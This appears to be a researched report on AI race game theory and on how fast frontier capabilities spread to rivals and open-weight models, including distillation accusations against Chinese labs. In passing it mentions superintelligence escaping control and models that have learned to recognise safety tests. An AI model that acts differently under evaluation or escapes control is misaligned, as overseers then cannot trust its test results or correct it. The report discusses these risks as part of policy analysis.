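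Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, found the same pattern in a game where a player loses 1 point for building, everyone loses 10 in a disaster, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other if there is no disaster. At a 50% chance of disaster, a player who builds alone expects −1, one who holds back while the other builds expects −10, and two builders expect −6 each. In this game, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and should do what the other player does if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, a player should never build, because disaster is so likely that avoiding defeat isn't worth the point lost by building.

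None of these numbers is a real measurement, but surveys give some idea of what researchers think *q* might be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, roughly half the field puts *q* near or above the threshold.

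The ratio of nine is a value judgement, and powerful people may not share it. Grace mentions that some people hope advanced AI will arrive in time to give them very long lives. A leader who expects to die without it may put *W* much closer to |*D*|, which would move the threshold towards 50%.

### If the rival builds anyway

If the rival builds, the table shows that building is better than pausing by half of (1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*). This is positive as long as winning is better than losing and the AI has any chance of working, so the table does not support pausing alone. The harm from a disaster cancels out of the comparison, as it did in the earlier models of a shared catastrophe. At *q* = 20% in the example, pausing alone gives −26 and joining the race gives −18.

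Let *r* be the probability a side assigns to its rival pausing. In the example, at *q* = 20%, pausing leaves the side 10 better off if the rival pauses and 8 worse off if the rival builds, so pausing is the better choice when 10*r* is more than 8(1 − *r*), or when *r* is above 44%. The side needs to be 81% sure that its rival will pause if *q* is 12%, but only 11% sure if *q* is 50%.

Fear of the rival matters here, though it didn't affect the threshold. If losing is worth −40 instead of −10, pausing while the rival builds lowers the payoff by 20, and the required confidence at *q* = 20% rises from 44% to 67%. A government that thinks its rival would rule the world badly can therefore accept the whole argument about shared disaster and still refuse to pause without strong evidence that the rival has paused too.

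Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state chooses to build superintelligence. The United States is about to develop it and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds because the risk is lower. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the choice, so much depends on whether each side could detect a secret project by the other.

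The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't fit this reasoning. It gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to the state that defects, so cooperating would be best whatever the rival did. Swapping the two figures produces the trust dilemma the text describes.

### The case for the democracies leading

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024 in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He accepts that superintelligence could escape control, but he thinks this makes an American lead more important, because only a country with time to spare can be careful.

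Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in the Gulf War. The coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

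Aschenbrenner also argues that a defeat might be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or rebel. Robots that obey one person would remove that risk, and AI could search every citizen's behaviour for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes. If he is right about permanence, *L* may be nearly as bad as *D*, which corresponds to the highest enmity in the 2013 model.

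He also doubts a treaty would hold. A government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear losing control will also see that a rival a few months ahead could stay ahead for good. Each side would then have a strong reason to break the agreement and would expect the other to break it. He thinks neither side could reach the level of confidence that, in the payoff table, it needs to pause.

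A lead can give a developer time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner suggests that a developer might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. A country two years ahead could do that and still lead by 18 months, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind. In another essay in Situational Awareness, he adds that China might be less cautious than the United States, so an accident could be more likely if China got there first.

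Dario Amodei made a similar argument in a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, calling for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". He still rejects an outright pause, partly because he wants to keep democracies ahead.

By Amodei's estimates, though, a six-month stop would usually use up at least half of the American lead over China. It would also be longer than the usual gap between American labs, so if one lab stopped alone, another would probably overtake it. American labs would have to slow down together to use the national lead for safety.

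Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the American government would use the lead this way. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants to dominate AI globally but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also think an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman explain that whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and every other American institution. A win by a democracy may therefore leave power with a handful of people.

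Trying to win could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal an American project's results, the United States gains no lasting lead, but if China can't, it has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing another nuclear power over research that looks harmless would be an enormous risk. But they think an attack becomes more likely once it is obvious that the other side's AI is improving itself.

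Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public behaviour that suggests it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. However, in 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. An American think tank cited the plan as a reason not to pause. A company's plan isn't a government programme, but this one makes it harder to assume that China will hold back.

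These objections weaken Aschenbrenner's case that an American victory would go well, but they don't address his claim that a dictator with a working superintelligence could do permanent harm. Someone who accepts that claim has to ask how likely the AI is to work, and whether that likelihood differs between competitors.

### When competitors differ

The simple table gives both sides the same *q*. To drop that assumption, suppose a careful developer's AI causes a disaster with probability *q*₁ and a rival's with probability *q*₂. To the careful side, winning is better than losing by (1 − *q*₁)*W* − (1 − *q*₂)*L* + (*q*₂ − *q*₁)|*D*|. With the same values as before, this gives:

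| Chance of disaster if the careful side wins | Chance if the rival wins | Value of winning | Value of losing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| 95% | 98% | −85 | −88.4 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 40% | 0 | −42 | 42 |
| 1% | 1% | 9 | −10.8 | 19.8 |

Who wins makes no difference in the first row, where Yudkowsky and Soares would place anything built with current techniques. In the last row, safety is nearly solved, and who wins matters because the two sides would use their power differently. Who wins matters most in the third row, where 27 of the 42 points come from the rival's greater chance of causing a disaster.

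The third row is the argument that safety-minded companies make for staying at the frontier. It is strongest if care makes a large difference to the outcome, which is least likely when nobody knows how to make the system safe. The argument also requires the company to win without becoming less careful.

Suppose the careful developer has a 30% chance of winning at its normal pace and a 50% chance if it hurries. Its expected payoff at the normal pace is −29.4. If hurrying raises its own chance of causing a disaster from 10% to 20%, its expected payoff is −26, so it should hurry. If that chance rises to 30% instead, the expected payoff is −31 and it should keep its normal pace. The two choices are equal when hurrying raises the chance to about 27%.

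But a rival may respond by cutting its own precautions, as participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han tended to do. If the rival's chance of a disaster rose from 40% to 50%, even the first kind of hurry would leave the careful developer slightly worse off, at −30.

Roussel and colleagues built a formal model of two states that can differ in how much care they take. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slows it down, but it may still win. One state starts ahead. The model produces four kinds of situation. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each would pause if it could count on the other to pause too. In "Subversion" the leader pauses while the state behind it races.

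Subversion shows how a careful leader can end up with a careless rival. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states behaved the same way, a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth nothing, and a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. At one of the paper's levels of technological uncertainty, racing against a paused leader raises the other state's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. That state expects 0.18 from racing and 0.10 from pausing, so it races. The leader still expects more from pausing, 0.57 compared with 0.47. Its pause cuts the overall risk of disaster from 15% to 5%, but all of the remaining risk comes from the rival. If a disaster were four times as bad as a safe win is good, the state behind would pause too.

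A developer can also lower its rival's *q* by doing safety research that the rival can use. Grace models a case in which AI is fairly safe, with a 7% chance of doom if nobody works on safety and an extra 5% chance that the rival will make poor use of an AI that works. Putting everything into safety reduces a developer's chance of winning from 50% to zero. But half of that work also benefits the rival, and Grace finds that the developer should still put everything into safety.

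A rough calculation shows why. It treats doom and poor use as equally bad, and leaves out a smaller risk in her model, settling permanently on a mediocre future. Racing then leads to a bad outcome about 9.3% of the time. Giving up the race to work on safety halves the risk of doom, to 3.5%, and brings the total risk to about 8.3%. By this calculation, racing becomes the better choice if the rival uses less than about 35% of the safety work.

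Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research for a similar reason, since it would give whoever finishes first a better chance of knowing how to align the system. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that a free country should finish first, but argues that safety work affects the race too little to matter and might even help. If that is right, wanting one side to win is no reason for that side to neglect safety.

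### Later systems and differing estimates

The analysis so far assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. That would be reasonable if its owner could stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, or could protect the world from any that were built. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption in their model but note that it may not hold, because a state that loses the race may still build its own system.

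Winning the race protects much less if the losing developer goes on to build its own system. Suppose a careful developer finishes first with a 10% chance of disaster, and its rival later builds a system with a 40% chance. The total risk is 46%, whereas it would have been 10% if the winner had stopped the rival. But to stop every other project in the world, the winner would need much the same dominance that Aschenbrenner fears a dictator could gain.

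Counting later systems also changes the choice between building and pausing. In the earlier example, with *q* at 20%, building was better by 8 if the rival was building too. If either system can cause a disaster, a second project raises the risk from 20% to 36%. Building then gives −32.4 and pausing gives −26, so a side should pause even if its rival doesn't. With these values, pausing is better whenever *q* is above about 11%. The usual objection to pausing, that the other side will build anyway, therefore depends on the second system adding little danger of its own.

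In the table, both sides also agreed on *q*. Suppose instead that one government puts it at 20% and the other at 5%, with the threshold still at 10% and only the first system counting. The confident government expects to gain 5 by building alone, so it builds whatever the other does. The worried government would have paused if the other had too. But with the other building, it expects −26 from pausing and −18 from building, so it also builds, even though it thinks a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe.

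The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is too confident. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its system safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will. Anyone seeking an agreement to pause would have to persuade the most confident developer, who can point to good results on safety tests that models have learned to recognise.

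## How fast AI ideas have spread between laboratories and to the public

The protection a winner gets from finishing first depends partly on how soon the others follow. Nobody can measure that delay for superintelligence, but researchers have measured how long developers took to catch up with the leading language models since 2020.

### What researchers can time

A lab usually keeps a discovery quiet for a while, then announces a model that uses it. A rival later matches that model, and later still someone releases an equally good open-weight one. If the discovery came in January, the announcement in July, the rival's model in November and the open-weight model the following March, the public would get the ability 14 months after the discovery. Most published figures start from the announcement and would put the delay at eight months.

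A rival can match a model through independent discovery, distillation or more computing power, without obtaining the idea behind it. Suppose an insight lets a lab train a model with a third of the usual computing power. A rival without the insight can build an equally good model by using three times as much computing power as the lab. Another rival might learn the insight on the day of its discovery but own so few chips that its models stay a year behind. A comparison of the models alone would suggest that the first rival had caught up and the second hadn't, although only the second has the idea.

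### The pace in other industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how fast technology leaks to rival firms, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

Mansfield's figures measure what firms know, so they are closer to the spread of ideas than most figures for AI are. A firm that knows how a competitor's product works may still need years to make one. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures something closer to use, which is how long one firm's publications take to cite another's work. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are much longer than Mansfield's partly because the second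 firm must learn of the work, build on it and publish the result before a citation appears.

AI moves fast by either standard. Rivals have often matched a leading model in less time than the firms Mansfield studied took to find out how a new product worked. But some rivals may have done so without learning how the leading model worked.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines in detail how one advance spread. It covers GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and eight similar models. Cottier used public sources and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had helped build large language models, to estimate when each developer finished its model, what it cost and how many people worked on it. Many of his estimates are very uncertain, with the top of the range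 ten times the bottom.

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. But DeepMind didn't publish the Gopher paper until December 2021, so an outsider at the time would have thought DeepMind took about a year and a half to match GPT-3.

The first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier counted a model as a copy if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B only just qualified, and Cottier later added that it was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. Meta gave the trained weights only to researchers it had approved. In November 2022, two and a half years after the paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly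 better than GPT-3.

Computing power was the main obstacle behind that delay, followed by the difficulty of hiring people who could train models as large as GPT-3. A lack of ideas can't explain most of the delay, because OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's design and training, and the developers of all the other models Cottier studied published such details too. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing power for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. For a typical project of this kind, he estimates that computing power costs 16 times as much as salaries.

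By 2022 Meta needed about $1.7 million for its final training run, a seventh of OpenAI's cost. Much of the difference came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. So a company could have cut the project's cost greatly just by waiting for better chips, even if it had learned nothing new.

Some published details saved time. GPT-3's paper gave its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, and Cottier estimates that this information cuts the computing cost of replicating the model by about 8%. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 but ended up with a smaller and weaker model. Cottier thinks the lack of open-source training code delayed that model by two months, but delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only two weeks. He thinks publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up projects most, followed by donated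 computing power and then free software for training large models.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but Cottier concludes that they had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably models would improve as they got larger. OpenAI could not easily announce the model without revealing this. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both labs' work by six months, with a possible range of one to 18 months. A DeepMind researcher told him that the Gopher team had already started building larger models, and that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push.

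So the seven months to Gopher partly reflect the spread of an idea, while the 23 months to OPT-175B mostly reflect how long it took a less advanced developer to get the money, chips and skill. Cottier also asked how soon someone else would have found the same thing if OpenAI had published nothing. He estimates six months, again with a range of one to 18, so OpenAI's silence might have delayed the discovery by as little as a month.

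### From o1 to R1

OpenAI was much more secretive about its next big advance. On 12 September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which reached several benchmark scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

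R1 came four months after o1-preview and only about six weeks after OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024. Four months is the better measure of how long competitors had to respond, because o1-preview revealed the advance to them.

R1 was an open-weight model, so the public got a comparable model at the same time as DeepSeek did. The public had to wait more than two years for a model comparable to GPT-3, although OpenAI had published the method. Whether a method is secret or published is therefore not a reliable guide to how quickly others will catch up. Other differences between the two cases probably mattered more. DeepSeek could build R1 on V3, a strong model it already had, and by 2024 many more companies had the chips and experience to train large models.

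Four months is also short enough to make independent work plausible. DeepSeek may have been training models to reason before o1 was released, or it may have started once o1 showed that the approach worked. The release dates are consistent with either explanation, and with distillation.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most regular measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer's own service. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open-weight model first does.

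In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the period since January 2026 it found an average of four months, which it describes in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) as a slight widening.

The lag of any single model is far less certain than these averages. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, which is below GPT-5's score from the previous August, to 159.3, which is above the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi. Kimi K2.6 could therefore have been anywhere from hardly behind at all to more than eight months behind.

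A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates lags from another index, run by the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, level with a GPT-5.4 model that was 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long GLM-5.2 took to reach GPT-5.4's level, not how long an open-weight model will take to reach 60.

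#### How the choice of test changes the lag

In 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that had looked close to the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as capable as models released two months earlier. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

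CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to the set before it saw any results. The model did well on established public tests. It got 90% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, it got 44% and Opus got 60%. Questions from public tests and similar material can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it, and prepare the model for those tests. This is harder with private tests, so they are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

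CAISI combined the results using a method from school examinations. The method assigns each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and estimates both by treating the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts capability into a score on which 200 more points roughly triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus should succeed about three times in four on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

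CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, whereas Epoch compares closed models with open-weight ones, but the leading open-weight models in these tests were Chinese. CAISI (2026) found a smaller lag for GLM-5.2, which was released in June. It judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and level in cybersecurity with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

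Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same result for GLM-5.2 on short cybersecurity tasks. According to its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI also tested it on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

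AISI is less confident in the network results because it has fewer such tests. It may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

#### Advances that open-weight models have not yet matched

Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. If open-weight developers matched easy advances in four months and hard ones in two years, early figures would cover only the easy advances. This matters for AISI's estimate because GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models released before the jump in cyber ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

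Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the strongest American models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On 41 real flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run code of the attacker's choosing, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20.

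In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the two organisations use different tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

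Even an open-weight model may need expensive hardware. For an individual without access to a data centre, the more relevant delay is how long models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take to catch up with the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that they do so within a year.

### Rivals at the frontier

The leading companies catch up with one another faster than open-weight developers catch up with them. According to the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's table, the lead passed between OpenAI and Google four times in seven months. OpenAI led with GPT-5 in August 2025, until Google passed it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Google went ahead again with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI passed it 14 days later with GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic was also close. It released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February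 as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and their scores differ by less than a point.

Some of these changes may not be real. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by about 0.3 points, while the margin of error on each score spans about ten points. Still, the close scores mean that several companies had reached about the same level at about the same time.

OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.4 Pro long before Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared, because a company can hardly discover how a competitor built a model, train its own and release it in 14 days. Such quick reversals are therefore poor evidence that ideas leaked from the overtaken model. Ideas may have passed between the two companies, probably months earlier, or the companies may have reached the same level with different methods.

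### How long labs keep results to themselves

All these figures leave out the time before the announcement. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, the safety researcher Buck writes that OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining (the long first stage of training on large amounts of text) about seven months before its release, and that it kept o1 secret for ten months.

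The figure for GPT-4 is plausible. Since OpenAI released the model in March 2023, the figure implies that pretraining ended around August 2022, which fits the six months that testers reportedly had with it. If so, much of the delay was for testing. When a lab holds back a model to make it safer, its rivals also learn of the advance later.

The ten months for o1 are less certain. Buck counts from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed at OpenAI, to o1's release in September 2024. OpenAI may have had the idea earlier. It may also have needed most of those ten months to turn the idea into a model as good as o1, in which case it wasn't holding back a finished product. The press reported on Q* in November 2023, so competitors knew that OpenAI had something, though not how it worked.

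If Buck's start date is roughly right, 14 months passed between Q* and DeepSeek's R1, ten of them before OpenAI announced o1. A study that measured from o1's release would miss most of the time when only OpenAI had the idea.

Sometimes competitors have an idea before anyone announces it. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. Cottier estimates that following them cuts the computing cost of a GPT-3-level model to about a third. The paper introduced the laws to the public and to smaller developers, but Buck says people at two of DeepMind's main competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, already knew them. He doesn't say whether they discovered the laws independently or heard about them.

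Cottier estimates that OpenAI also delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper by four months, and that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly.

Buck also estimated how far into the future he would have to see, with his usual sources, to learn as much that is useful for AI safety as he would by joining a frontier lab. His answer was about 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. This is one of the few estimates for AI that concern knowledge rather than model performance. But it is an informed guess, and it applies to someone who hears industry rumours and often talks to researchers at the labs. Most outsiders would presumably be further behind.

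Buck thinks the labs have few important technical secrets, partly because open-weight models aren't far behind even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. He concedes that these developers probably used a good deal of distillation, so their methods may be further behind than their models. A commenter on his post thinks labs have kept many trade secrets from the public, and that far more ideas pass between labs than from labs to open-weight developers. If that is right, an idea could reach every frontier lab within weeks and still take years to reach the public, even while open-weight models improved every few months.

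### Which delays measure ideas

| What the delay covers | Length | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's decision to develop something, until rivals know | 12–18 months | Mansfield | Knowledge of plans |
| A new product or process, until rivals know how it works | About 1 year | Mansfield | Ideas |
| One firm's science, until another firm cites it | 3.3 years | *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* | Use of ideas |
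| One firm's technology, until another firm cites it | 4.8 years | *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* | Use of ideas |
| Extra wait before the GPT-3 and Gopher papers | 4 and 9 months | Rethink Priorities | Secrecy |
| GPT-3 paper to Gopher's completion | 7 months | Rethink Priorities | Capability, and partly an idea |
| GPT-3 paper to OPT-175B | 23 months | Rethink Priorities | Capability |
| End of GPT-4's pretraining to its release | About 7 months | Buck | Secrecy and testing |
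| Q* to o1-preview | At least 10 months | Buck | Secrecy and development |
| o1-preview to R1 | 4 months | Release dates | Capability, and partly an idea |
| Closed to open-weight models, general ability | 3 months (2025), 4 months (2026) | Epoch AI | Capability |
| American to Chinese models, general ability | 6–8 months (2026) | CAISI | Capability |
| Closed to open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months (July 2026) | AISI | Capability |
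| Closed to open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months (October 2026) | Epoch AI | Capability |
| Frontier to consumer hardware | Up to 1 year | Epoch AI | Capability |

Capability delays don't differ from idea delays by a fixed amount, so one can't simply be converted into the other. Two competitors had the idea behind Chinchilla before it was announced, whereas everyone had the method behind GPT-3 for 23 months before anyone managed to copy the model. To measure idea delays directly, researchers would need to know when each lab first tried a technique and where the lab learned it, and labs have little reason to disclose either.

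The delays may also change. Buck expects competition to shorten the wait before release in the near term, since OpenAI probably can no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview a month after its staff began using it, even though it did not release the model to the public at first. But if one company used AI to speed up its research and pulled clearly ahead, it would be under less pressure to release anything. Outsiders would then be comparing their models with products that the leader had already surpassed internally.

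## The routes by which ideas leave a laboratory

OpenAI and Anthropic may have heard about the Chinchilla scaling laws from someone at DeepMind before DeepMind published them. Ideas leave labs by many routes, and a rival learns more from some than from others. It may learn only that something works, or it may get an outline of the idea, or the full recipe with the code, the settings and a record of what failed.

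### Papers and released code

Released code can give others most of what they need to put an idea into practice, whereas a paper usually only outlines it. In September 2019 Nvidia published Megatron-LM, software for training large language models. Meta used it to build OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, and EleutherAI used it for its own model. A student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, said that with this code and enough money a high-school student could do the same. This kind of spread is easy to trace because developers usually say which free software they have used.

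A company can also publish an idea but withhold part of the method. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 didn't explain the software used to train the model, and other researchers seem to have spent time working out the missing techniques.

### The product itself

A product shows rivals that something is possible, even if its maker explains nothing. GPT-3 attracted far more attention after people began posting examples of what it could do than when OpenAI published the paper. Cottier estimates that it arrived about 11 months (range 5 to 17) before experts would have expected such a model, so other labs learned something new from its success.

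How much else a product reveals depends on the idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a subtle training trick may leave no trace that outsiders can detect. But the general idea of a reasoning model such as o1 is easy to notice and reconstruct.

Once a developer has demonstrated an ability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, attributes this to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge. A cheaper reproduction therefore doesn't prove that a secret leaked.

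### People who move and people who talk

Researchers who change employer take their knowledge with them. They may remember enough to reproduce a simple technique, but nobody can memorise tens of thousands of lines of code. Geoffrey Irving, the DeepMind safety researcher who told Cottier how work on Gopher began, had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, shortly before that work started. DeepMind finished Gopher 14 months after he arrived. These dates can't establish that he brought any ideas with him, and he doesn't suggest that he did. In most job changes, outsiders can't tell what a researcher passes on, even though the move itself is public.

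People can also leak a compact idea in conversation. Experts at a RAND workshop said that someone could give away an insight as important as the transformer's attention mechanism in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In 2020 a press article seems to have described DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, or early work towards it, 11 months before the company announced it, though this link is a guess based on the article's description. Presumably somebody had talked, but readers learned only that such a project existed.

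But ideas that are easy to explain don't always get out. Aschenbrenner says people at trading firms told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their secrets. This is hearsay, but it is a reason to doubt that AI companies must leak everything they know.

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can give a rival an ability without the idea behind it. The rival's engineers learn more if those answers include the original model's reasoning, because they can see how it breaks a problem into steps.

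In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives much larger figures from a report that Anthropic published in September. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days.

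| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May–July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
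| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

The jump in DeepSeek's figure could reflect heavier use, better detection or both. The same is true of Alibaba's. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Anthropic later reported 151 million for May to July. Either at least 122 million of those came after the period covered by the first figure, or Anthropic had missed many of them the first time.

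#### How sure the attribution is

Anthropic says it identified each of the three companies in February with high confidence. It matched technical records of the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own systems. None of the three had replied when TechInformed published its report on the accusations.

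Other American organisations have made similar claims. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo that February accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

On 8 September, the U.S. agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government likely knew of it. They also say DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1, which makes it harder to attribute R1's quick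 arrival after o1 to independent work alone.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. The state-run Global Times reported that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

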